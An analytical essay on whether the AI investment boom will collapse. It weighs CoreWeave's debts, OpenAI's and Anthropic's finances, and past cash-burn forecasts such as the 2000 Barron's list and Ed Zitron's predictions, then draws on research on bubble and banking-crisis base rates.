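Demand, however, is strong. CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter was 168% higher than a year earlier, and it raised its prices twice. Its customers have signed contracts worth $132.5bn, up from $104bn in June. Albergotti (2026), in *Why the AI bubble fears are overblown*, argues that the boom will not end for lack of money. Dan Greenhaus of Solus Alternative Asset Management told CNBC that for three years people had treated successive setbacks as the beginning of the end, only to see shares reach new highs. He declined to treat CoreWeave's troubles as more significant than the earlier setbacks. But he also expected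 the riskiest borrowers to struggle if interest rates kept rising, and named CoreWeave as such a borrower.

The $132.5bn is weaker evidence than it looks because CoreWeave can collect it only by delivering, and the company has contracted for 4.6 gigawatts of electricity but is using only about 1.7. Some of the money must also come from OpenAI, which depends on investors for part of its cash.

Both sides can be right about different debts. The demand that makes Meta's contract valuable protects the vehicle's lenders. CoreWeave's bondholders can still lose money if data centres open late or interest takes too much of the company's income. A default by CoreWeave would not necessarily end the AI boom, since its customers would still want the chips.

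Neither CoreWeave nor any of its vehicles had missed a debt payment by early December 2026, so there had been no collapse in that sense. The company said it was complying with its loan terms, and it had not disclosed any cash trap, refund or cancelled contract. Its shares did collapse in October by the 40% threshold used earlier for internet shares, but shares are a claim on future profits and can fall that far without a default.

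### Dates that will test the bearish case

Warnings about data-centre debt include dates, which many crash forecasts lack. The table lists events that would help show whether the pessimists are right.

| Date | Event | What would support the bearish case |
|---|---|---|
| By February 2027 | CoreWeave expects $9bn of prepayments and deposits | Customers pay much less |
| February 2027 | The August vehicle starts repaying its $2.6bn loan | It needs help from CoreWeave |
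| By mid-2027 | The March vehicle starts repaying its loan of up to $8.5bn | Data centres open too late to fund the repayments |
| During 2027 | $11.0bn of principal falls due | CoreWeave sells unsecured bonds at high yields or asks for more time |
| 2028 | Oracle's Jupiter campus in New Mexico is due to be ready | Oracle defers its payments |
| 2029 | Meta starts renting the Louisiana campus | The campus is late |
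| About 2029 to 2030 | Three-year contracts behind the August loan end | The chips rent for too little to repay the rest |
| 2031 | $2.75bn of CoreWeave's bonds fall due, and a $14.2bn Meta contract ends | Lenders will not refinance and Meta does not renew |
| About 2033 | Meta can first leave the Louisiana campus | It leaves and has to pay under its guarantee |

The size and due date of the 2031 bonds come from Kirkland & Ellis (2026), the law firm that advised CoreWeave. The end date of the Meta contract comes from a less reliable source, Faisal (2026), *CoreWeave Lines Up a $4.5 Billion Meta-Backed Loan at 7%*.

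The earliest test has already begun, with another vehicle due to start monthly repayments on a $3.1bn loan in November 2026. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026) describes the loan as the first of its type that investors could trade publicly. Investors can therefore sell it on bad news, without waiting for a missed payment.

On 24 September Oracle notified the developer of its campus that it wanted to defer payments if events outside anyone's control kept the campus from opening in 2028. Lenders reacted, and $18bn of loans linked to the campus traded at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar, although Oracle said that such notices "do not, by themselves, establish a project delay".

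But a missed date does not have to lead to a default. When a data centre was delayed in November 2025, CoreWeave's customer agreed to a new delivery schedule and a later end date for the contract, and CoreWeave kept the contract's full value.

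## Forecasts that companies would run out of cash: internet firms in 2000 and AI firms since 2024

OpenAI, one of CoreWeave's largest customers, spends far more than it earns and covers the difference with investors' money. Several writers have forecast that this money will run out. The best-known use of their method was on internet companies in 2000, and the outcome is known.

### The Barron's list

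On 20 March 2000, ten days after the Nasdaq peaked, the American financial weekly Barron's ran Willoughby's cover story *Burning Up*, about internet companies that were short of cash. He reported that at least 51 of 207 companies would run out of money within twelve months. He wrote that many would fail to raise more and would have to close or sell themselves to stronger rivals.

The research firm Pegasus had calculated how long each company's cash would last. It started with the cash each company reported for 31 December 1999 and assumed that revenue and expenses would continue at the previous quarter's rate.

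The companies that Barron's named met very different ends.

| Company | Cash left in March 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CDNow (music) | Less than 1 month | Bertelsmann agreed to buy it in July 2000 for $117m |
| Peapod (groceries) | About 1 month | The Dutch grocer Ahold put in $73m and took control |
| drkoop.com (health advice) | 3 months | New investors rescued it in August 2000, and it went bankrupt in December 2001 |
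| FTD.com (flowers) | About 6 months | It stayed in business and merged with its parent in 2002 |
| Amazon | 10 months, or 21 with new borrowing | It made its first quarterly profit at the end of 2001 |
| eToys (toys) | 11 months | It went bankrupt in March 2001 |

Only eToys failed close to the calculated date, but Barron's was right that most of these companies were in serious trouble. CDNow's owners had to sell in a hurry and received almost two thirds less than the $300m-plus they had expected from an earlier merger. These six are among the best-known companies in the article, and the others may have done better or worse.

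Several companies objected to the method, and some issued press releases disputing the study on the day it became widely known, according to InternetNews' *Gloomy Internet Study Still Attracting Attention*. The internet provider Juno said its spending varied with the seasons, so one quarter was a poor guide to the next. Netzee, which served banks, had a $15m credit line that Pegasus had not counted. The online pharmacy PlanetRx blamed a one-off investment for its high figure, but it closed within a year.

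Pegasus repeated the exercise in June with figures for the first quarter of 2000. Willoughby, in *Up In Smoke*, reported that the companies had cut their combined cash burn by 24%, to $1.15bn. But the number with less than a year's cash had risen from 59 to 66, in a slightly larger sample. Together, the companies had enough cash for 13 years, but the weakest could still run out because those with plenty had no reason to share it.

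Some investors had used the March list to find companies desperate enough to accept bad terms. Tim DeMello, who founded the online grocer Streamline.com, said at least nine firms he had never met sent him offers within days of the article, on terms he called "really onerous". By June, venture capital firms that had flown out to see him four months earlier were not taking his calls. Streamline.com closed that November.

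Later in the year Barron's published another Pegasus study, which covered 335 listed internet companies. According to a summary by CIOL, an Indian technology site, the study found that more than a third would run out of cash by the end of 2001.

The forecast did well largely because share prices collapsed just as it appeared. Internet shares lost half their value between their peak and June. Scott Sipprelle, an investor quoted in the March article, said a company's burn rate matters only "when the stock price comes unglued". *The coming unicorn bust* (Lashinsky, October 2015) called the Barron's study prescient and applied its lesson to private technology companies worth more than $1bn. Some of those companies failed, but investors kept funding most of the sector for another six years.

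### Amazon's three deadlines

Within three months, estimates of how long Amazon's cash would last rose from 10 months to 21 and then 35. Barron's based the first estimate on the December accounts. Its second included the €690m (about $681m) of convertible bonds that Amazon sold in February 2000, though Barron's gave the amount as $690m, apparently mistaking euros for dollars. The Register's *Dotcoms burn up cash less quickly* (2000) reported the June estimate of 35 months. Amazon had not raised another large sum since the second estimate, so its measured burn rate must have fallen by about 45% for 21 months of cash to become 35 three months later.

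Ravi Suria, a bond analyst at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, thought such figures made Amazon look safer than it was. A retailer that sells $100m of goods in December collects the money at once but may not pay its suppliers $80m until February. Its cash on 31 December therefore includes $80m that it must soon pay out. Suria looked instead at working capital, which is cash and other short-term assets minus bills due soon.

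On 23 June 2000 Suria published a 28-page report advising investors to avoid Amazon's convertible bonds. *Street eyes Amazon's credit* (Richtmyer, 2000) reports that Amazon's shares fell more than 19% that day, partly because analysts were also questioning the company's growth. According to Commoncog, a business education site, Suria predicted that Amazon would run out of cash within four quarters unless it raised more money or drastically cut its spending.

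Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, replied that the report was incorrect and that Suria had not called the company before publishing it. As the law firm Pinsent Masons reported at the time, Bezos said Amazon had a billion dollars in cash and would generate more from its operations over the rest of the year. Amazon did generate more, mainly because of Christmas sales. Suria had expected trouble in the first half of 2001, but Bezos thought the forecast was that the money would run out by about December.

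When the first half of 2001 arrived, Suria (2001) moved the date, saying in *Revisiting Amazon's Liquidity Issues* that problems were likely "later on this year". But Amazon had announced 1,300 job cuts in January, and it received $100m from AOL in July. It did not run short of cash that year.

Amazon's survival does not strictly refute the June 2000 forecast, because Amazon both raised money and cut its spending. The February 2001 version was wrong. Investors who sold after the June 2000 report still avoided a large loss, since the shares fell more than 80% further before their low in autumn 2001.

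Amazon was also lucky to sell its bonds in February 2000, about a month before the Nasdaq peaked, when investors were still willing to buy them. Suria thought Amazon might already have gone out of business by July 2000 without that sale, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. A forecaster could not have learned from Amazon's December accounts that it would raise this money, which gave Amazon time to change its business.

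### Zitron's conditions for OpenAI

Ed Zitron runs a small public relations firm and writes a widely read newsletter attacking the technology industry. His *How Does OpenAI Survive?*, published in July 2024, listed five things OpenAI would have to do to survive for more than two years. It relied on estimates from Efrati and Holmes's *Why OpenAI Could Lose $5 Billion This Year*, which had just appeared on the technology news site The Information. Those estimates put OpenAI's 2024 spending at about $4bn on running its models, $3bn on training them and $1.5bn on staff, and its revenue at $3.5bn to $4.5bn, which implies a loss of $4bn to $5bn.

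Zitron concluded that OpenAI needed to raise at least $5bn a year. It had raised $11.3bn in its history, and the largest single funding round of the previous decade was $14bn, by the Chinese payments company Ant Group. OpenAI was still in business when the two years ended in July 2026.

| What Zitron thought OpenAI had to do | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Manage its difficult relationship with Microsoft | It had renegotiated the terms |
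| Raise more money than any startup ever had, and keep doing so | It had done this |
| Cut costs "by a factor of thousands of percent" | Each task cost much less, but total spending had grown |
| Find uses for its models that no AI researcher had thought possible | It had not, since researchers had long expected AI to write code and do research |
| Create and automate enough jobs to justify the investment | Still in dispute |

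OpenAI met the funding condition by a wide margin. Its $6.6bn round in October 2024 was not a record, but it raised a record $40bn in March 2025 and announced another $122bn in March 2026. Since OpenAI survived without meeting the fourth condition, Zitron was wrong that it had to meet all five.

But he was right about how large the sums would be. OpenAI expects to burn $45bn in 2026, according to press reports summarised in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). That is about four times the total it had raised by July 2024.

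### OpenAI's finances in late 2026

In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI's revenue was $10bn and its operating loss was about $13.5bn, including the cost of paying staff in shares. Its costs were about $2.35 for every dollar of revenue, compared with the $1.90 to $2.40 that the 2024 estimates imply. Its revenue has grown roughly tenfold since then, but growth alone has not brought it closer to covering its costs.

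The $45bn burn is also about 80% more than OpenAI had forecast for the year. For 2027, it expects revenue to triple to about $105bn and burn to fall slightly, to $40bn. If revenue came in 20% lower and spending didn't change, it would burn $61bn. In a July presentation, OpenAI forecast burning $278bn between 2026 and 2030. If that total still holds, $193bn of it will come after 2027.

Investors have become less generous. OpenAI reportedly raised $11bn in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026), having first sought $1.4 trillion (Ehsan, 2026). In early December it was still trying to complete a scaled-back $20bn round and had given investors more time. It has no rating from the main credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list its shares at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless investor sentiment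 improved quickly.

OpenAI could still fund itself at a lower valuation. At $1.25 trillion, it could raise $45bn by selling new shares equal to about 3.6% of its value. At half that valuation it would have to sell 7.2%, which would dilute existing shareholders more but still keep the company running. OpenAI would be in danger if investors stopped buying at any price it would accept.

### The 18-month bet

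Sebastian Mallaby, who writes about finance at the Council on Foreign Relations, set a firmer date than Zitron had. In a January 2026 New York Times essay, *This Is What Convinced Me OpenAI Will Run Out of Money*, he bet that OpenAI would run out within 18 months. That meant by mid-2027, the date Ferreira gave in *OpenAI could reportedly run out of cash by mid-2027*.

Unlike Zitron, Mallaby thinks AI is extremely useful. He noted that models had repeatedly defied sceptics and that more than a billion people used them every month. Most did not pay, because they could switch to another free model if one company began charging. He expected that to change once a model knew its user so well that switching became painful, and he thought AI companies would then make large profits. To last until then, OpenAI had to raise money from investors, while Google, Microsoft and Meta could use money from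 their other businesses.

Two months later, in March, investors promised OpenAI $122bn, three times the record that had impressed Mallaby. OpenAI currently forecasts that it will burn about $65bn between January 2026 and the middle of 2027. The $122bn alone would cover that almost twice over if investors pay all of it. If they paid only half, that $61bn and the $11bn from November would still just about be enough, even without the cash OpenAI already had. Mallaby will probably lose the bet unless spending rises again or investors go back on their promises.

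But he was right to expect OpenAI's cash needs to grow quickly. The essay cites OpenAI's own projection that it would burn more than $40bn in 2028, and the company is set to pass that figure two years early.

Mallaby may have moved his deadline in a later interview, Prof G Media's *This Is How OpenAI Goes Broke*. According to the programme's summary, he sees "a real chance" that OpenAI runs out of money within the next 18 months. If the summary describes his view accurately, his forecast has become both later and less certain. Suria's deadline for Amazon had also moved later.

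### Anthropic's share-offering documents

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, published detailed accounts on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported that its revenue for the first half of the year was about 13.5 times higher than a year earlier. An accounting charge on convertible notes made up $72.4bn of its $80.7bn net loss.

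Suppose a company borrows $100m through notes that its lenders can exchange for a fixed number of shares. If the share price triples, the notes are worth about $300m, and the company may have to report a $200m loss even though it has paid out no cash. A reader who treated Anthropic's net loss as cash burn would have concluded that the company was close to failing, when its operations brought in $3.9bn.

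The two companies now look very different.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10.0bn | $16.8bn |
| Operating loss | $13.5bn | $0.6bn |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.35 | $0.03 |

*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141bn by October and still had $131bn of it. In November the company raised more than $100bn in the largest share offering on record. It listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion and was worth $1.4 trillion in early December.

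These figures are strong evidence that a company can sell this technology for roughly what it costs to provide, but Anthropic could still run out of cash. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at about $800bn, more than three times its October cash and the November proceeds combined. It must pay most of that out of future revenue or raise more money. Nearly half of its revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which compete with it for customers. Growth slowed in the third quarter, and its profit margin, excluding pay in shares, fell from 19% to 11%.

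### Dan Luu's review of Zitron's record

In 2026 the programmer Dan Luu checked Zitron's forecasts in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. He says he asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, without telling it to favour correct or incorrect ones, and then read or skimmed the original posts. He rejected some of ChatGPT's interpretations and removed predictions that nobody could prove wrong or that were bound to come true.

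Almost everything left had failed. These are some of the clearest cases.

| Zitron's claim | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta was "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026 |
| Google's forecast of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was absurd | Gemini reached 750 million by the deadline |
| The coding company Cursor would sell cheaply, and even $10bn was implausible | It sold for $60bn in 2026 |
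| The AI bubble would pop "No later than Q2 2026" | OpenAI had raised a record sum that March |

The last forecast fails by Zitron's own standard. In 2025, *AI Bubble 2027* defined the bursting of the bubble as a series of events in which large technology companies would pull back, investment would dry up, and AI companies would shut down because they could not raise money, go public or find a buyer. By the end of June 2026, none of this had happened on a large scale. Anthropic's share offering followed five months later.

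Luu also criticised how confidently Zitron made these claims. Zitron wrote that Google's chief executive should lose his job over the Gemini forecast. Luu argues that someone who speaks with such certainty should almost never be wrong, and Zitron often was. The journalist Timothy B. Lee also found that a spreadsheet Zitron used to estimate Anthropic's revenue counted ten days in March twice and left out ten days in February.

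Luu found that Zitron's claims after November 2025 were mostly about the future or too vague to test. He quotes Zitron as saying that it "isn't super useful to attach things to time". A more recent claim is also hard to test. *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* (Heer, 2026) quotes Zitron telling Vanity Fair that large language models are probably a $30bn-a-year industry without "all of the insane financialization". Anthropic alone earned $33bn in the first nine months of 2026. But Zitron could reply that some of its customers were spending investors' money, and he did not say how much of such revenue to exclude.

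### Collapse or raise more money

Luu left out one prediction that other critics had counted against Zitron. A Reddit user had listed Zitron's claim that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months as a failed forecast. Luu read the original and found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. OpenAI raised the money, so the prediction was correct.

Luu still gave Zitron no credit for the forecast, arguing that anyone could have made it with at least 99.9% confidence. OpenAI itself expected to lose money for years, and a company that loses money must find more or close. Efrati and Holmes had already written in July 2024 that OpenAI would need more cash within about a year.

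This is fair to the either-or claim on its own, but Zitron's July 2024 essay went further. He predicted that OpenAI would need more money than any startup had ever raised, when the record was $14bn and OpenAI was losing about $5bn a year. That is a substantial forecast about costs, whereas predicting only that OpenAI would need more money is nearly empty. The forecast came true within nine months. Zitron's mistake was to treat such a sum as almost impossible to raise, a judgement about investors that no analysis of OpenAI's costs could support.

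### The case for Zitron

Zitron's defenders can also point to the caution in his original essay. He wrote, "What I am not saying is that OpenAI will for sure collapse", and admitted that he had no inside information. He argued that OpenAI could not last more than a few years without a rare combination of technological breakthroughs and "financial wizardry". The technology then improved greatly, and investors supplied unprecedented sums. His defenders could therefore argue that he correctly described how unusual OpenAI's survival would have to be.

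His reporting has been useful too. The Economist's *The future of OpenAI in 2026* cites leaked Microsoft figures that he published in November 2025. They showed that OpenAI spent more on running its models in the first half of 2025 than it received in revenue.

*Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces a reader's defence of Zitron's broader case. The reader expects many heavy users to switch to cheaper models that anyone can download, leaving OpenAI and Anthropic unable to earn enough to meet their commitments. The reader also expects insurers and private lenders to share the losses if companies build more data centres than customers need. The reader is not sure that either company will go out of business, and thinks larger firms will eventually absorb them.

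Zitron's July 2024 writing can be read as only a warning about difficult conditions. But he later forecast a collapse, naming the second quarter of 2026 as the latest date for the bubble to pop.

### Limits of the review

Luu's sample was not random. ChatGPT may have picked predictions that people had already discussed, and the most discussed ones are often the most embarrassing. Luu says his post almost certainly contains errors, and he corrected one after a reader pointed out that he had probably matched a prediction to the wrong OpenAI model. Only one person judged which claims were testable. Luu does not appear to be an AI enthusiast, though. In an earlier review, he found that only 7% of a set of predictions by the futurist Ray Kurzweil had come true, while Kurzweil's admirers cite 86%.

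The failures are also not independent, because one mistaken belief can produce many wrong forecasts. Someone who believes that models have stopped improving will also expect AI companies to sell cheaply, chatbots to attract few users and investors to lose patience. Counting each failure separately exaggerates how much new evidence they provide, although it still matters that Zitron kept the belief for so long.

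Timing is a bigger problem in judging the financial predictions. Until a collapse happens, reviewers can grade only the forecasts of it whose dates have passed, and all of those are wrong. A reviewer who checked Dean Baker's 2002 housing warning in 2005 would have marked it wrong. Luu's result shows that Zitron's dated warnings failed, but it is much weaker evidence about whether OpenAI can pay its bills in 2028.

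This defence does not apply to claims about what AI can do, because readers can test those claims without waiting for a crash, by checking whether models improved between 2024 and 2026.

### Which parts were early and which were wrong

In July 2024 Zitron called generative AI "a product with no mass-market utility". Luu found that he also repeatedly claimed, in 2024 and 2025, that language models could not, for fundamental reasons, get much better. Both premises were false. Models have improved a great deal, especially at programming, mathematics and science. Businesses have adopted them quickly enough to raise OpenAI's annual revenue from about $4bn to an expected $35bn in two years. Mallaby cites a Wharton business school survey in which three quarters of companies reported a positive return on their AI spending, though another study had found that only one project in 20 succeeded.

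A future collapse would not make these two claims true. If OpenAI failed next year because it had spent too much on data centres, Zitron would have been right that it was fragile but wrong about an important part of the reason. Some of his supporters say he is merely early, which could be true of a forecast that investors will stop paying. It cannot be true of the claim that models have made no progress since 2024, because they have already improved.

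Mallaby's essay shows that the claim about costs and funding does not depend on the two false premises. He accepts that AI is improving and that people want it, but doubts that investors will pay for OpenAI's losses until it makes a profit. Better models made part of the problem larger, because OpenAI responded to growing demand by spending more. But demand also made investors more willing to pay, which a forecaster who expected little demand had no reason to anticipate.

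Zitron makes a related argument, also unresolved, in *Anthropic and OpenAI Have Begun The Subprime AI Crisis*. He argues that AI companies sell their services far below cost, and that their losses will eventually force them to raise prices for all the businesses that have come to rely on them. Anthropic's small operating loss suggests that its prices need not rise much. To cover its third-quarter costs, OpenAI would have to more than double its revenue without spending more.

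Results over the next year will be better evidence than the arguments made so far. If OpenAI reaches $105bn of revenue in 2027 while burning no more than $40bn of cash, the funding argument will be much weaker. If it misses that target and investors refuse to cover the difference, the argument will have been right about OpenAI, though the shortfall will have come later than Zitron expected. Mallaby thought the most likely outcome was a takeover by Microsoft, Amazon or another rich company, much as Bertelsmann took over CDNow four months after CDNow appeared on the Barron's list.

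## What delayed each collapse, and how often booms collapse at all

The forecasts about OpenAI and CoreWeave are still unresolved, so earlier booms are the best guide to how long a predicted collapse can take to arrive. For each case, the table measures the time from one well-known warning to the collapse. A dash under "Warning" means no single warning stands out.

| Case | Warning | Peak | Collapse | Wait | What supplied the delay | What ended it |
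|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet shares | December 1996 | March 2000 | 2000–2002 | 3.3 years | Investors who kept buying or holding | Investors sold |
| American subprime mortgages | August 2002 | Mid-2006 | 2007 | 5 years | Refinancing while house prices rose | House prices stalled and lenders withdrew |
| Enron | March 2001 | August 2000 | December 2001 | 9 months | Hidden losses | Disclosure |
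| Bank conduits | – | July 2007 | August–September 2007 | – | Bank guarantees | Lenders refused to renew |
| Japanese banks | – | 1989 (shares), about 1991 (land) | November 1997 | – | Renewal of bad loans, with official support | Other lenders refused the banks cash |
| Chinese developers | January 2010 | 2021 (sales) | December 2021–May 2022 | 12 years | Buyers' deposits and government easing | Government limits on debt |
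| American banks with office loans | May 2024 | Early 2022 | None | 2.6 years so far | Loan extensions, often with part repayment | – |
| AI companies and data centres | July 2024 | Unknown | None | 2.4 years so far | Investors' money, prepayments and new loans | – |

In all six collapses, people who had been supplying cash stopped. Investors ended the internet boom, although no due date forced them to sell. Lenders brought down the conduits and Japan's weakest banks, and stopped offering the refinancing that subprime borrowers needed. Conduit lenders could withdraw their money within weeks, but the decision on whether to refinance a subprime loan usually came two or three years into it.

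China's government caused much of the delay by easing policy whenever the property market weakened, then helped end the delay by limiting developers' debt. Enron's was the only one of these collapses that began with the exposure of hidden losses.

The delays also came at different stages. Internet shares, American house prices and Chinese property sales kept rising for years after the warnings, so early critics had to wait for the peak. In Japan, anyone betting on a bank failure already knew that the boom was over and had to guess when lenders would stop funding the banks.

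### Why famous cases mislead

Six of the eight cases collapsed and the other two are unfinished, so the table contains no boom that faded gently or proved justified. Most histories of bubbles have the same flaw, because writers choose cases that ended badly. Suppose 20 of 100 booms collapse. If historians describe 18 of those 20 but only two of the other 80, their readers will see a collapse rate of 90%.

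People also tend to remember a warning only if a collapse followed, and the apparent wait depends on the choice of warning. The subprime collapse came five years after Dean Baker's 2002 paper, but just over two years after The Economist's cover story of June 2005.

To estimate how often booms collapse, a researcher has to define a boom without looking at what came next, list every past example, including those now forgotten, and then count the collapses. The share of booms that collapsed is the base rate.

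### Industries whose shares doubled

Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018), in *Bubbles for Fama*, did this for American industries. The title refers to Eugene Fama, the Nobel-winning economist who doubts that anyone can identify bubbles in advance. They looked for industries whose shares had returned at least 100% in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. To exclude industries that were only recovering from earlier losses, they also required a return of at least 50% over five years.

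They found 40 such run-ups between 1928 and 2012. After 21 of them, the shares crashed, meaning they fell at least 40% from some point in the next two years. The normal chance of a crash in any two-year period was 14%.

Larger run-ups were more dangerous. In the table, a further boom means beating safe investments by at least 40% over the next two years.

| Minimum rise in two years | Number of run-ups | Crashed | Had a further boom |
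|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% | 14% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% | 18% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% | 10% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% | 13% |

The pattern was similar abroad. Half of 107 run-ups in 31 countries ended in a crash, against a normal rate of 24%.

A trader who bet against all 40 American run-ups would have made almost nothing on average. The industries that crashed lost 42% over the two years after the signal, but the others gained 46%. Health-care shares, for example, met the test in April 1978 and rose another 70% by April 1980, never falling more than 12%. Fama was therefore right that a steep rise does not predict low average returns, even though it makes a crash much more likely.

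Even a correct call usually came early. On average across the 21 crashes, prices peaked six months after the signal and rose another 30% in that time. Nine of the peaks came within three months. At the other extreme, computer hardware shares met the test in March 1999 and more than doubled over the next 17 months.

Software shares met this mechanical rule's condition in the same month, 11 months before their peak, so its signal came about as early as Stanley Druckenmiller's warning that spring. Alan Greenspan's speech came more than two years before both.

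The six-month average understates how long a forecaster might have to wait, because the study counts an industry that crashed in the third year as one that did not crash. Greenwood and colleagues set this two-year limit so that nobody could call a bubble in 1996 and claim in 2000 to have been right.

Forty run-ups are also a small sample. Even if they were all independent, the true crash rate could plausibly lie between 37% and 68%. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the crashes fall into roughly eight periods, such as 1928–1929 and 1999–2000, when several industries boomed together.

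### Signs that a run-up will end badly

Some run-ups looked different from the start. These are averages for the 40 American cases at the time of the signal.

| | Later crashed | Did not crash |
|---|---|---|
| Return over two years | 172% | 141% |
| Part of that return earned in the second year | 123 points | 91 points |
| Companies that had recently issued at least 5% more shares | 34% | 22% |
| Change in volatility ranking over the past year | Up 9 points | Down 3 points |
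| Sales growth | 29% | 23% |
| Trading volume ranking | 67 | 70 |

Crashes were also more likely when younger companies had risen more than older ones and when the whole market was expensive. The differences in sales growth and trading volume could easily be due to chance. Greenwood and colleagues tested 11 features, so a few would look useful by luck, but at least five still helped to predict returns after they corrected for this.

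The American figures give some support to Owen Lamont's use of share sales as a sign of an AI bubble, though the equivalent difference abroad was not statistically significant. Lamont also used a different measure from *Bubbles for Fama*, which counts how many companies issue shares. He added up the value of the shares, and SpaceX's listing dominated that total.

Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026) repeated the exercise in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*. They found 48 run-ups in industry data from 1926 to 2024 and 52 in older records from 1871 to 1938. In both, prices were roughly flat on average after the signal, as in the original study.

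They also found that industries that had doubled in a single year were more likely than usual both to crash and to boom again. They concluded that a boom is mostly a sign that an industry is volatile, and so prone to large moves in either direction. Volatility cannot be the whole explanation, because Greenwood and colleagues had found that among similarly volatile industries, those with large run-ups were much more likely to crash.

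### Whole stock markets rarely halve

The odds of a collapse look much lower for entire national markets. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) covers about 40 national stock markets between 1900 and 2014, including some that closed because of wars or revolutions. In 460 cases, a market doubled over three years. A year later, 4.6% of these markets had halved, and after five years 10.4% were below half their level at the end of the boom. The normal rates were about 2% after one year and 6% after five. Over five years, a market that had doubled was about twice as likely to double again as to halve.

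Faster booms were somewhat more dangerous. Of 72 markets that doubled in a single year, three halved in the next year, and about 15% were down by at least half after five years.

Much of the gap between a 53% crash rate and a 10% one comes from how the two studies measure a crash. Suppose an index stands at 100 at the signal, climbs to 130 and then drops to 78. It has fallen 40% from its peak, so *Bubbles for Fama* would count a crash. But it is only 22% below its level at the signal, so it would not count in the other study, which looks for a halving from that level.

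Even after the American boom of the 1990s, stocks did not halve by Goetzmann's five-year measure. The S&P 500 was about 18% lower at the end of 2004 than it had been five years earlier. Single industries also swing more widely than whole markets, which average out the gains and losses of many industries.

A longer American record shows a similar pattern for moderate booms. Goetzmann and colleagues found 394 months between 1792 and 2024 in which share prices had risen by at least 50% over the previous three years. Within the next five years, prices rose by at least another 50% in 144 of those cases and lost the entire earlier gain in 50.

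They say that booms of every size are followed by further booms more often than by reversals, but their counts contradict this for the largest booms. After prices had doubled in three years, there were ten full reversals and seven further doublings. Neither number is reliable, because neighbouring months often belong to the same episode.

A boom can continue for decades after prices have doubled. Shares in the Casa di San Giorgio, a financial institution in Genoa, doubled in price in 1602. Goetzmann calculates that an investor who sold in 1603 would have missed a 20-year boom and would have waited 80 years for the price to fall back.

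### Credit booms and banking crises

Debt is a stronger warning sign than share prices, at least for banking crises. *Predictable Financial Crises* (Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues, 2022) studied 42 countries from 1950 to 2016. It used a list of crises in which either many banks failed and bank shares fell more than 30%, or panicked lenders pulled short-term money out of banks. Such a crisis began in about 4% of country-years.

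They defined a danger zone, which they call the "R-zone", by growth over the previous three years. A country is in it if debt growth ranks in the top fifth of the whole sample and price growth in the top third:

- **Business danger zone:** business debt has grown by more than about 9% of GDP, and share prices have risen by more than about 30% after inflation.
- **Household danger zone:** household debt has grown by more than about 8% of GDP, and house prices have risen by more than about 14% after inflation.

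The table shows how often a crisis began within one to four years.

| | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business danger zone | 13% | 27% | 45% | 48% |
| Household danger zone | 14% | 26% | 37% | 41% |
| Fast-rising share prices, average growth in business debt | 2% | 9% | 11% | 13% |
| Average growth in both | 5% | 7% | 8% | 10% |

A share boom without a debt boom barely raised the odds of a crisis. When a country had both at once, as Japan did in 1988, a crisis followed within three years in 15 of 19 cases.

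These figures also imply a hazard rate for each year, which is the chance of a crisis in that year if none has happened yet. In the business danger zone, the rate is 13% in the first year, about 15% in the second, 25% in the third and only 5% in the fourth. A forecaster therefore has reason to become less confident if three years pass without a crisis and debt has stopped growing quickly. The pattern is uncertain because the business danger zone includes only 75 country-years.

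A continuing boom produces a new signal each year. The United States entered the household danger zone in 2002, the year of Baker's warning, and stayed there through 2006, and the crisis came in 2007. If a signal counts as correct only when a crisis follows within three years, the signals of 2002 and 2003 were false alarms and those of 2004 to 2006 were correct, although all five came from the same boom. Taking account of similar booms abroad, Greenwood and colleagues put the chance of an American crisis within three years at 31% in 2002 and 51% in 2006.

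Conditions abroad mattered even for countries without a boom of their own. Germany was far from both danger zones in 2007. The same method still gave it a 37% chance of a crisis because so many other countries were in those zones, and a crisis began in Germany in 2008.

When a crisis followed, the first warning came an average of 2.9 years ahead in the business danger zone and 3.7 years ahead in the household one. But 55% of business warnings and 63% of household warnings were not followed by a crisis within three years. The two tests together missed 18 of 50 crises. A looser test missed nine, but only a fifth of its warnings were followed by a crisis within three years.

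### How early the credit gap gives warning

Central banks often use a simpler measure called the credit gap, which is the ratio of private debt to GDP minus that ratio's long-term trend. If the trend is 150% and the actual ratio is 160%, the gap is 10 percentage points.

Officials must choose how large a gap should count as a warning. *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises* (Drehmann, 2013) tested several thresholds on 33 crises in 39 economies. A gap above 2 points preceded 91% of the crises but also gave a false alarm in about 44% of normal periods. Raising the threshold to 10 points cut false alarms to about 15% of normal periods but caught only 70% of the crises.

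Other measures of debt can reduce false alarms further. *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, Bank for International Settlements, 2018) compared several. A warning counts as correct in the percentages if it came at any time in the three years before a crisis.

| Warning sign | Crises caught | False alarms in normal periods |
|---|---|---|
| Credit gap of at least 9 points | 80% | 21% |
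| Households' debt payments unusually high relative to income | 68% | 13% |
| The same, with a lower threshold, after a boom in property prices | 69% | 8% |

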